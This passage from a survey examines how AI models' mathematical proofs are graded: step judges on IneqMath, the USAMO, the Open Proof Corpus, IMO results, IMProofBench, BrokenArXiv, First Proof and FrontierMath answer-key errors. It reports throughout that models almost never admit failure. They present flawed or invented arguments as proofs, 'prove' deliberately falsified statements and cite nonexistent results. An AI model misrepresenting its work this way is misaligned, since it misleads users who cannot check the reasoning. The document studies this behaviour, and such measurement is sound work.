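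Trying numbers is one such method. In the relation problem above, a = b = 1 gives 2 on both sides, and a = 1, b = 4 gives 5 on the left and 4 on the right. These two trials leave only ≥ and "none of the above". GPT-4.1 did much the same on a harder problem with three variables. It set them all to 1, then tried other values, including 1, 4 and 16, and correctly answered ≤.

For a bound problem, each trial puts an upper limit on C. If an expression must always be at least C and equals 2 at a tested point, then C cannot be more than 2. But no number of trials can show that the expression never drops below 2 at an untested point. A model that answers with the lowest value it has found will be right whenever it has tested the point where the expression is lowest.

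In many olympiad inequalities, the maximum or minimum is easy to find because it occurs where all the variables are equal. One IneqMath problem asks for the smallest C such that abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C for positive numbers that add up to 5. OpenAI's o4-mini stated that, by symmetry, the maximum must occur where all five are equal, and got C = 5. The answer is right, but symmetry doesn't guarantee that equal values give the maximum. For positive a and b with a + b = 2, the expression a² + b² is also symmetric, and equal values give its minimum.

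Numerical work can lead to a proof if it yields an exact result. *IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for polynomial inequalities. One of its methods tries to write the difference between the two sides in terms of sums of squares, which cannot be negative. A numerical solver computes the coefficients as decimals, but these satisfy the required identity only approximately, and the small remainder could be negative somewhere. The system therefore looks for nearby fractions that satisfy the identity exactly, checks them in exact arithmetic and translates the result into a Lean proof. A model that stops at the decimal coefficients has not completed the proof.

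Part of the difficulty seems to be finding an approach to the proof. On 200 problems from the training set, V rose by up to 11 points when Sheng and colleagues gave models the theorems used in human solutions.

### Could the judges' mistakes explain the gap?

Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on about 80 solutions from the development set. The final-answer judge made no mistakes. The counts below for the step judges follow from their published accuracy, precision and recall, assuming that a positive verdict means "no fault found". That assumption fits the judges' instructions and the examples of their errors.

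| Judge | Sound solutions passed | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Toy case | 37 of 38 | 36 of 42 |
| Logical gap | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Approximation | 40 of 41 | 37 of 39 |
| Calculation | 46 of 47 | 10 of 32 |

The calculation judge is by far the weakest. Its precision of 0.68 means that about a third of the solutions it passed contained a calculation error, and it missed 22 of the 32 flawed solutions. In one example, it extracted only one expression from a solution with several calculations and never checked the incorrect calculation. At these rates, the true share of test solutions with a calculation error would be closer to 16% than to the reported 6.8%.

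This weakness makes V too high, so it cannot have created the gap. False alarms would make V too low, but each judge raised only one. If such errors are independent, a sound solution has about a 91% chance of passing all four judges, and correcting for that would raise Grok 3 mini's V from 6.0% to 6.6%. The counts probably make the judges look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the team chose the model behind each judge partly by its results on these same solutions. Even so, false alarms would have to be many times more common to explain the 65-point gap.

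The judges can also miss whole classes of error. One problem asks for the smallest value of a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle and add up to 3. Sheng and colleagues present a solution by o4-mini as correct and call it rigorous. The solution shows that a² + b² + c² is at least 3 and that abc is at most 1, then concludes that the expression is at least 3 + 4/3. This does not follow, because an upper limit on abc cannot give a lower limit on 4abc/3. The same argument would prove that a² + b² + c² + 100abc is at least 103, but sides of 1.45, 1.45 and 0.1 give about 25. The solution is a false positive because its final answer, 13/3, is correct but its reasoning is flawed.

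Another solution printed as correct relies on the false claim that (v + w)/√((u + v)(u + w)) is less than 2u/(2v + w) + 2u/(2w + v) for all positive u, v and w. When v = w = 1 and u is close to zero, the left side is almost 2 and the right side is almost 0. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that none of the four step judges is designed to check symbolic algebra.

The team did catch an error in a solution that the logical-gap judge passed. The problem was to find the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C for all x, y and z between 0 and 1. The model set y = z = 1 "without loss of generality", although this does lose generality. The expression is then never positive, and the model found a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27. It answered 4/27, which happens to be correct (the true maximum occurs at x = 2/3, y = 0, z = 1).

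### The output limit and later scores

The main results have a different problem. Sheng and colleagues limited most reasoning models to 10,000 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), and some models need more than that to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.0% of answers right under this limit and 68.0% with 30,000 tokens. The IneqMath leaderboard gives results for several models at both settings:

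| Model | A, 10,000 tokens | V, 10,000 tokens | Gap (points) | A, longer limit | V, longer limit | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 54.5 | 68.0% | 7.5% | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.0% | 4.5% | 7.5 | 73.0% | 9.5% | 63.5 |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 16.0 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 | 68.0% | 43.5% | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 28.0% | 8.5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 19.5 |

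The longer limit is 30,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and 40,000 for the others. The short limit made several models look worse than they were. It also narrowed the gap between answer and step scores for all five models, because a model that runs out of tokens before answering cannot produce a correct answer with flawed steps. A small gap under a short limit is therefore not evidence of careful reasoning, and the limit does not explain the headline gap for o1.

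The leaderboard also shows that the paper's claim that even top models score below 10% under step-by-step checks is out of date. That was true of o1, but o3 had already reached 21.0% in the same set of results. In the February 2026 version of the leaderboard, GPT-5 is first with 47.0%, followed by o3-pro and a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 46.0% each. The newest entries are from August 2025, so the leaderboard includes no models from 2026.

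Answer scores reflect little of this progress. With the longer limits, o1 slightly beats GPT-5 on answers, but GPT-5's V is six times o1's. Grok 4 has the highest answer score on the leaderboard, 76.0%, but its V is only 8.0%. The 68-point gap between its two scores is wider than Grok 3 mini's.

### Skipped steps and false steps

A step can be true even if the solution skips the work that justifies it. In one example, o4-mini had to minimise (a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² for positive a and b that add up to 1. It found the correct value, 25/2, at a = b = 1/2, and claimed that the second derivative confirms a minimum, without calculating that derivative. The claim is true and takes one line to check, since the second derivative of (x + 1/x)² is 2 + 6/x⁴, which is always positive. The solution also wrongly assumed that symmetry rules out an extreme point anywhere else. o4-mini fixed both faults after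 criticising its own work once.

Sheng and colleagues tried this kind of self-criticism on 40 test problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's V rose from 43% to 48%, a difference of about two problems.

The published scores do not show how many solutions failed only because of a logical gap, but they limit the possible number. If logical gaps no longer disqualified a solution, Grok 3 mini's V could be at most 24.0%, the share of its solutions that passed the toy-case judge, so its gap would still be at least 47.5 points. For GPT-5 with 30,000 tokens, V would be at least 53.5% and the gap at most 13 points. Grok 4's gap could be anywhere from 19 to 53.5 points. Unfinished write-ups may therefore explain much of the gap for some of the newer models, but they cannot explain most of Grok 3 mini's.

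The rule on approximations is stricter than mathematics requires. It forbids any arithmetic on rounded values, even when the margin is too wide for rounding to matter, as when o3-mini added three decimals to get 2.774 and compared the sum with 1. (That solution's more serious fault was generalising from this one case.) With 40,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed the approximation judge on 80% of its solutions, so this rule alone capped its V at 20%.

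Formal proofs in Lean avoid these disputes. In 2025, the IneqMath team translated its problems into Lean and gave specialised proving models 32 attempts at each. The best, Goedel-Prover-SFT, proved 14.0%. By October 2026, He and colleagues' system had proved 175 of 186 inequalities (94%) from four other benchmarks. The problems differ, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The later system also starts from a complete statement of the inequality, so its score measures only the ability to prove a bound, not to find one.

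## Contest proofs graded by experts

Human experts have also graded models on contest problems that ask for a full proof. In early 2025, models that matched the best students on short-answer contests received almost no marks for their proofs. By July 2026, several models had received full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

American students qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) through earlier contests, including the short-answer AIME. The USAMO has six problems over two days, each requiring a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the March 2025 problems within hours of their release, before any model could have trained on them.

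Each model wrote four solutions to every problem. All four graders had been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year, then marked anonymous PDFs of the solutions. Two graders marked each problem independently. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the team wrote one for each problem, using solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum that the graders had checked. A solution could earn up to seven points, with partial credit for real progress.

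The first six models all scored below 5%. The team later added five more, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which earned about a quarter of the marks. The table shows average points for six of the eleven models, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Other four problems | Total (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
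| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Nearly all the points came from problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks. The later results are slightly less reliable than the first six because the graders were not fully blind to which model wrote each solution. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 also came out two months after the contest, so its training data could have included the problems.

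The answer to Problem 5 is much easier to find than to prove. The problem asks for every positive whole number k such that the sum of the k-th powers of the binomial coefficients in row n of Pascal's triangle is divisible by n + 1, for all positive n. When n = 2, the sum is 1 + 2ᵏ + 1, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even. This rules out every odd k and suggests the correct answer, "all even k". The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

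### How the proofs failed

The graders classified the first error in each failed solution as faulty logic, an unproved or false assumption, a wrong approach, or a slip in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. o3-mini, for example, often called a step "trivial" when the proof depended on it. Models also tended to try the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Their calculations were mostly sound, although the original DeepSeek-R1 made more slips than the others.

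Petrov and colleagues trace some of the failures to outcome training. Developers usually tell a model to put its final answer in a box so that a program can find and reward it, and many models boxed an answer on the USAMO even when the problem didn't call for one. On problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but its later reasoning led it to box only the number 2. Models also generalised from a few small cases, as many did on IneqMath. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead cited results that do not exist.

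The models almost never reported that they had failed to solve a problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts at problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. The models' claims to have a proof therefore gave a reader almost no information, whereas a student's claim is somewhat reassuring because students usually know when they cannot solve an olympiad problem.

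The USAMO results do not measure the gap between A and V, because some of the problems have no short answer to match and all of them are harder than typical AIME questions. A model could fail them because it cannot write proofs or because it cannot solve problems that hard.

### Proofs behind correct answers to the same problems

Much the same team separated the two explanations in a larger project, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which collected 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 contest problems. Over four weeks, 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds like those of the USAMO graders marked each proof correct or incorrect. Their instructions specified which small omissions were acceptable, so the standard was a little looser than requiring every step to be flawless.

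Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges err independently and at the same rate, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so the labels are probably lenient.

For one part of the corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues used 112 short-answer problems from MathArena, a platform that tests models on newly held contests. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer and had the judges decide whether the reasoning was a valid proof. They then combined these judgments with each model's answer accuracy to estimate how often it gets both the answer and the proof right. This measures A and V on the same problems, which comparing the AIME with the USAMO cannot do.

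Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. With 112 problems, sampling error on a single score is up to about 9 points in either direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two drops.

The gap for o3 is between 25 and 30 points, depending on how one reads the paper. It gives 59.5% as the share of o3's "answers containing a correct proof", which could mean a share of all problems or only of those o3 answered correctly. The first is more likely, because the sentence describes a chart of answer accuracy beside the stricter score. In that case, V is 59.5%, and a loss of almost 30 points puts A just below 90% and the false-positive share at about a third. If the loss is instead almost 30% of A, then A is about 85% and the gap is about 25 points. If 59.5% is a share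 of correct answers, the false-positive share is 40.5%.

The method may slightly exaggerate the gap. When a model's first answer was wrong, the team let it try again until it got the answer right, which made lucky answers more likely. This matters little for a model that is usually right the first time.

So part of the shortfall on proofs was real, and it varied widely between models that would have scored the same on an answer-only test. But the gap was small for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its poor result on the USAMO must have come mainly from the difficulty of the problems, since it could usually justify its answers to easier ones.

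The corpus also confirms that models seldom indicate when they have failed to solve a problem. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model had not solved the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those. o3 was also the model whose correct answers most often lacked a proof.

### Why answer and proof benchmarks cannot simply be subtracted

A much larger difference appears in IMO-Bench, a set of tests by Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 short-answer problems, which experts adapted from past olympiads so that remembering the originals would help less. IMO-ProofBench has 60 other problems that require proofs, 30 basic and 30 advanced. The proof scores below are the share of available points that experts awarded.

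| Model | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

GPT-5's answer score is 46 points above its advanced proof score but only 7 points above its basic proof score. Neither difference is the gap as defined here, because the scores come from different sets of problems. On a single set, V could not be higher than A, yet Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's basic proof score is 12 points higher than its answer score.

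Differences in labelled difficulty explain little of GPT-5's 46-point gap between the answer problems and the advanced proof set. About 29% of the answer problems are at the hardest IMO level. The advanced set consists of five complete six-problem papers, and a typical IMO paper has two problems (33%) at that level. Familiarity with the problems may matter more. IMO medallists wrote 18 new problems for the advanced set, while every answer problem is a reworked version of an existing one. o3 earned 52.4% on the six advanced problems taken from the 2025 USAMO but 15.1% on the new ones.

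The proof scores also include partial credit, so GPT-5's 20.0% could come from six perfect proofs and no credit on the other problems, or from fewer perfect proofs and a little credit on many others.

Small proof sets also produce unstable scores. Petrov and colleagues scored o3 at 22% on the 2025 USAMO, averaged over four attempts per problem. The 52.4% from Luong and colleagues covers the same six problems, apparently with one attempt at each. Luck, different instructions and different graders could all have contributed to the gap.

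*The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) asks how much of the drop in scores on proof contests comes from harder problems and how much from having to write a sound proof. The Open Proof Corpus answers this question for its 112 problems. IMO-Bench cannot answer it, but it shows that in 2025 most models were far from being able to prove new olympiad problems, regardless of their final-answer scores.

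### From the 2025 IMO to the 2026 contests

The first signs of rapid improvement came at the IMO in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the publicly available models that MathArena tested, with 31.55% of the marks. *MathArena* (2025) reports that no model it tested reached 40%, although the best outperformed the top 1% of human participants across all its contests. In the same month, unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, or 83%.

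The president of the IMO confirmed Google DeepMind's score, and according to Dawn (2025), the IMO's graders found most of DeepMind's solutions easy to follow. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade each proof independently. According to an AFP report in The Himalaya Times (2025), the organisers could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

The unreleased models may have been more reliable than public models at writing proofs, rather than having a new kind of ability. The research organisation Epoch AI looked at olympiad problems rated 7 on a common difficulty scale. Public models had solved each of the five that MathArena tested, at least once but not consistently. The unreleased models solved all three problems of that difficulty at the 2025 IMO in their only attempt.

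Dekoninck and colleagues found that o4-mini, too, could often write a valid proof but did not do so dependably. On a set of hard problems, a single attempt produced a correct proof 26% of the time. The rate rose to 47% when the model wrote eight proofs and chose the best by comparing them in pairs.

By the spring of 2026, ordinary released models had caught up. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the expanded MathArena platform, gives scores on the 2026 USAMO and on short-answer contests. A jury of three models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The last column is calculated from the other two.

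| Model | Short-answer contests | 2026 USAMO proofs | Proofs minus answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | +5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | +12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | −31.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | −15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | −21.3 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | −21.5 |

GPT-5.5 does better on proofs than on answers partly because the short-answer tests include problems chosen to be hard for models. One of these tests, Apex, consists of 12 problems that every model tested in August 2025 failed. On the AIME and another 2026 student contest, GPT-5.5 got 97% of answers right, about the same as its score for proofs.

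Its USAMO score also limits how large the true gap can be. It scored 98.2% over four attempts at each of six problems, which means it lost 3 of 168 points. At least 21 of its 24 proofs therefore earned full marks, and at most three could have been false positives. According to Enterprise DNA, a training company, GPT-5.4's main failure was to argue that the statement in problem 5 was false and offer an invalid counterexample.

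Other graders saw the same progress. The organisers of the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, agreed to have their official jury mark AI submissions in December 2025. The jury, which knew the solutions came from AI, gave 86% to a DeepSeek model running in a system built for writing proofs. That score would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

At the 2026 IMO in July, models from two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu and Huawei, scored 42 out of 42. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) identifies the Xiaohongshu model as dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three in its family. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to return solutions within a time limit. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the rules prohibited human help,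 and Xiaohongshu's solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. An investor who tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI on the same problems reported 42 points for all four.

When a model gets a perfect score for its proofs, that score cannot be lower than its final-answer score on the same problems. Lenient grading could still explain a perfect score, but on October 29, 2026, four systems also tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified proofs. Formal proofs had lagged in 2025, when Dekoninck and colleagues compared them with informal proofs on undergraduate contest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of its set in ordinary language, while the best specialised model for writing Lean proofs managed less than 19% on the benchmark from which that set was drawn.

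### Whether answer scores still mislead

The claim that final-answer scores are a poor proxy for proof ability can mean that they overstate what a model can prove, or that they rank models incorrectly. The first claim is largely out of date for the best models on contest problems, given the 2026 results. The second is true mainly for models with similar answer scores.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relation. It is 0.86 for the seven models in the 2026 table and 0.83 for the 13 models that Luong and colleagues tested on both answers and advanced proofs. Answer scores are therefore a fair guide to proof scores when the models range from weak to strong. But among the seven of those 13 models that scored between 60% and 74% on answers, the correlation falls to 0.32. In that group, Grok 4 ranked first on answers but fourth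 on advanced proofs, while o3 ranked sixth on answers but second on advanced proofs.

Claude Opus 4.6, the clearest case in 2026, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-v4-Pro on answers but 14 points lower on proofs. Part of the reason may be an output limit like the one that distorted the IneqMath scores. Enterprise DNA reports that Opus 4.6 ran out of output space on four of its 24 USAMO attempts. Full marks on all four would have raised its score by at most 17 points, to 64%. That would have put it just ahead of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but still behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and well below its own answer score.

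*Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof contests are too small to compare models reliably. With only six problems, the 48-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is still harder to attribute to chance than the 4 points between Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6. But it is little evidence of how often either model reaches a correct answer through flawed reasoning. To measure that for Opus 4.6, graders would have to read the reasoning behind its correct short answers, as the judges of the Open Proof Corpus did for o3.

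Progress has also been uneven across models and tests. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores up to March 2026. On the advanced proof set, Aletheia scored 91.9%, Gemini 3 Deep Think 76.7%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking 35.7%. DeepSeek-Math-V2 scored 99% on the basic set but 61.9% on the advanced one.

Cheaper models still lose marks that the leading models do not. The software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. In its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff, at about 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5. Someone choosing such a model for work that depends on its proofs would learn more from the 12 points it lost than from its score on a short-answer contest.

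## Research mathematics

Few research questions have a short answer that a program can check, and few people can judge a proof for any given question. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) addressed both difficulties in *IMProofBench* by asking mathematicians to write proof problems in their own fields, add short-answer subquestions, and grade the models' proofs. The July 2026 version has 77 problems and 129 subquestions from 44 contributors.

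### Proofs paired with short answers

A model works on each problem with web search, Python and computer algebra software. It receives the subquestions only after it submits its proof. The problem's author grades the proof from 0 to 3, where 3 means a complete solution, without knowing which model wrote it. A program grades the answers to the subquestions.

In one problem, the model must find a formula for N(g), the number of "stable graphs" of genus g with exactly three edges. A stable graph is a connected network whose points carry whole-number labels, subject to certain rules. The subquestions are to find N(3), N(8) and N(10,000), which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the first few cases correctly, then claimed without justification that the formula had to be quadratic. The true formula is cubic, and some of its coefficients depend on the remainder when g is divided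 by 6. Gemini's general solution was wrong, but it still earned credit for N(3) = 9. A model can find N(3) by listing cases but would struggle to find N(10,000) without a correct general method.

In the 2025 version, Grok 4 had the best score on subquestions, 52%, and GPT-5 wrote complete proofs for the largest share of problems, 22%. By July 2026, GPT-5.4 led on both measures. It scored 75% on the subquestions of the 45 problems that had both kinds of score, and it completely solved 49% of the benchmark's proof problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro completely solved 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%.

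The 26-point difference between GPT-5.4's two scores is not the gap A minus V, because the two percentages cover different sets of problems and a subquestion is easier than the proof it accompanies. A model that finds N(3) by careful counting has solved that subquestion soundly, even if it never finds the formula. Across the problems with both scores, the correlation between subquestion scores and proof grades was 0.51, so subquestion scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in proof grades.

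The proof grades are uncertain. Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade 43 of the questions independently and compared the grades in pairs. Two graders gave the same grade 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. Since a complete solution and "major progress" are one point apart, some of this disagreement affects the 49%. Graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 67% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some of the additional graders marked a proof wrong only because they did not know a theorem it cited, so Schmitt and colleagues' own grades are probably better than these figures suggest.

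A typical failed proof contained a single unjustified assumption or false claim that made the problem much easier, often introduced as a "well-known result". Sometimes several models relied on the same one, so a user comparing their answers would have seen a false consensus. The models almost never reported being stuck, even on the 23 problems that were open when submitted. GPT-5 solved one of those in December 2025.

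### False statements offered for proof

MathArena, the platform that ran the contest tests in the previous section, measures this reluctance to admit failure directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes two sets of questions that MathArena draws from the abstracts of new research papers. ArXivMath has 103 questions with a short answer, such as a number or a formula. BrokenArXiv has 87 statements that a language model has altered to make them false, for example by reversing an implication. "Every differentiable function is continuous" would become "every continuous function is differentiable", which is false because |x| has a corner at zero. The model under test is asked to prove the altered statement, and it passes if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot find a proof.

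This design avoids most of the difficulty of grading proofs. If the statement is false, any supposed proof must contain an error, so nobody has to find it. A model judge only has to decide whether the response claims to prove the statement, and the MathArena team found the judge almost perfectly accurate at this. The main assumption is that the original paper was right.

| Model | ArXivMath: correct answers | BrokenArXiv: false statements not "proved" |
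|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 45.0% | 9.2% |

GPT-5.4 is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on answers but 34 points behind on false statements. It can write good proofs, earning 95% of the marks on the 2026 USAMO, where every problem could be solved, but it still "proved" more than 60% of these false statements.

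The difference between the two columns isn't meaningful either, because they measure different behaviour on different questions. BrokenArXiv's prompts are also misleading, since asking for a proof implies that one exists. But a mathematician testing a new conjecture often asks for a proof without knowing whether there is one. Suppose half of the conjectures are false and a model proves every true one correctly. At the rates in the table, 22% of the proofs GPT-5.5 claimed would be of false statements, compared with 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These shares would be higher if the models failed to prove some of the true conjectures.

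### First Proof and the line between patchable and fatal flaws

A fairer test of research ability uses true statements whose proofs no model can have seen. *First Proof* (2026) posed ten such questions in February, all from its organisers' research, and published encrypted solutions. Anyone could try the questions for a week, and nobody formally graded the results.

OpenAI's attempt shows why formal grading was needed. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) estimated that at least five of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. The company had also thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that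 the project's rules forbade such help.

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and asked the thirty referees mentioned in the opening section to judge the solutions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that call public models many times. The referees did not know which system had written a solution, and the organisers used their reports to give each of the 39 submissions one of four grades:

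| Grade | Criterion | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that someone can readily correct | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to fix | No |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | No |

Whether a proof passes therefore depends on how much work it would take to repair, so a proof with a real error can pass. Journals use the same standard, which makes sense for experts who can fix a small slip but would be less suitable for readers who can't. Referees gave the "minor revisions" grade for inadequate citations as well as for mathematical errors, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

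Some referees asked the organisers where one grade ended and the next began, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* attributes a slight uncertainty in the final scores to proofs near the pass mark. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used a test set drawn from the 39 submissions. The set excludes one system whose proofs were full of errors. Of the remaining submissions, about 30, it includes only the 16 on which the referees agreed, 13 of them flawed and 3 correct. The referees therefore disagreed in some way on almost half of the submissions from the three better systems.

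Together, the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems, counting each problem that at least one system passed. The best single system may have passed on fewer. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the university systems, reports passes on six problems and a technical failure on another. A single query per problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems in the paper's comparison, at a cost of about $12 per problem.

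One proof, on random differential equations, used a new approach that impressed the referees, but the systems usually did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved problem 2 by adapting a proof from an earlier paper by the problem's author, and several solutions reused that paper's wording and labels without citing it. Referees also repeatedly found proofs that covered routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed through the hardest one, citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Such a proof would get a high average score under step-level grading, because most of its steps are correct.

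In the third round, released on 14 October 2026, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an admitted partial result received zero for correctness, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). A system could therefore score higher by withholding a proof that was too likely to be wrong. For example, if a wrong proof lost half as many points as a correct one gained, submitting a proof would raise the expected score only if its chance of being right was above one in three. The survey warns against pooling these results with the second round's, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

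### When the answer key is wrong

Besides giving credit for bad reasoning, grading final answers can deny credit for sound reasoning. This happens when the reference answer is wrong, and it makes answer accuracy understate what a model can do. Verified accuracy is also too low in these cases, because it requires the same match with the reference answer.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished problems, is a well-documented case. Its 350 problems range from advanced undergraduate level to research level. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and nobody grades its reasoning. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems thoroughly, and the final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives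 the details:

| Problem set | Original size | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI announced the new version on 12 June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and called the errors "small but critical". Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every error had caused a correct solution to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored at most 58% on the original problems. Part of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on the old Tiers 1–3 and Fable 5's 87% on the new ones therefore comes from corrections to the test rather than better models.

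Smaller corrections had already shown how such errors arise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records two from January 2026. In one, Epoch AI fixed a faulty grading program, and five model configurations gained credit for a problem they had already solved. In the other, it corrected a misstated problem and ran the new version on every model that had scored above 10%. Two configurations solved it. Each problem was worth about 2 percentage points on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19%. Epoch AI also found an error in the wording of a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

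Reading the models' solutions is a good way to find such errors. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, collected 100 research-level questions with short answers from 49 mathematicians. After an AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, the authors revised 12 questions and the organisers removed three. The authors later corrected four reference answers after comparisons with the models' answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

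The last review covered only the questions that no model had solved, so it could find wrong reference answers that had lowered scores but not wrong ones that a model had matched. Lucky answers may also have raised some scores. Contributors had to make their answers unguessable, but several questions turned out to have very few possible answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% of its runs, yet it solved 44 of the 100 questions at least once in 20 attempts, including 19 that it got right in three or fewer of those attempts. Nobody graded the reasoning, so it is unclear how many of these rare successes were sound.

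The best single-run score on the Leipzig questions rose from 44 in May 2026 to 91 in September. Unlike the May models, the September models could search the web and run code, so the increase is not all due to better models.

### What a formal proof guarantees

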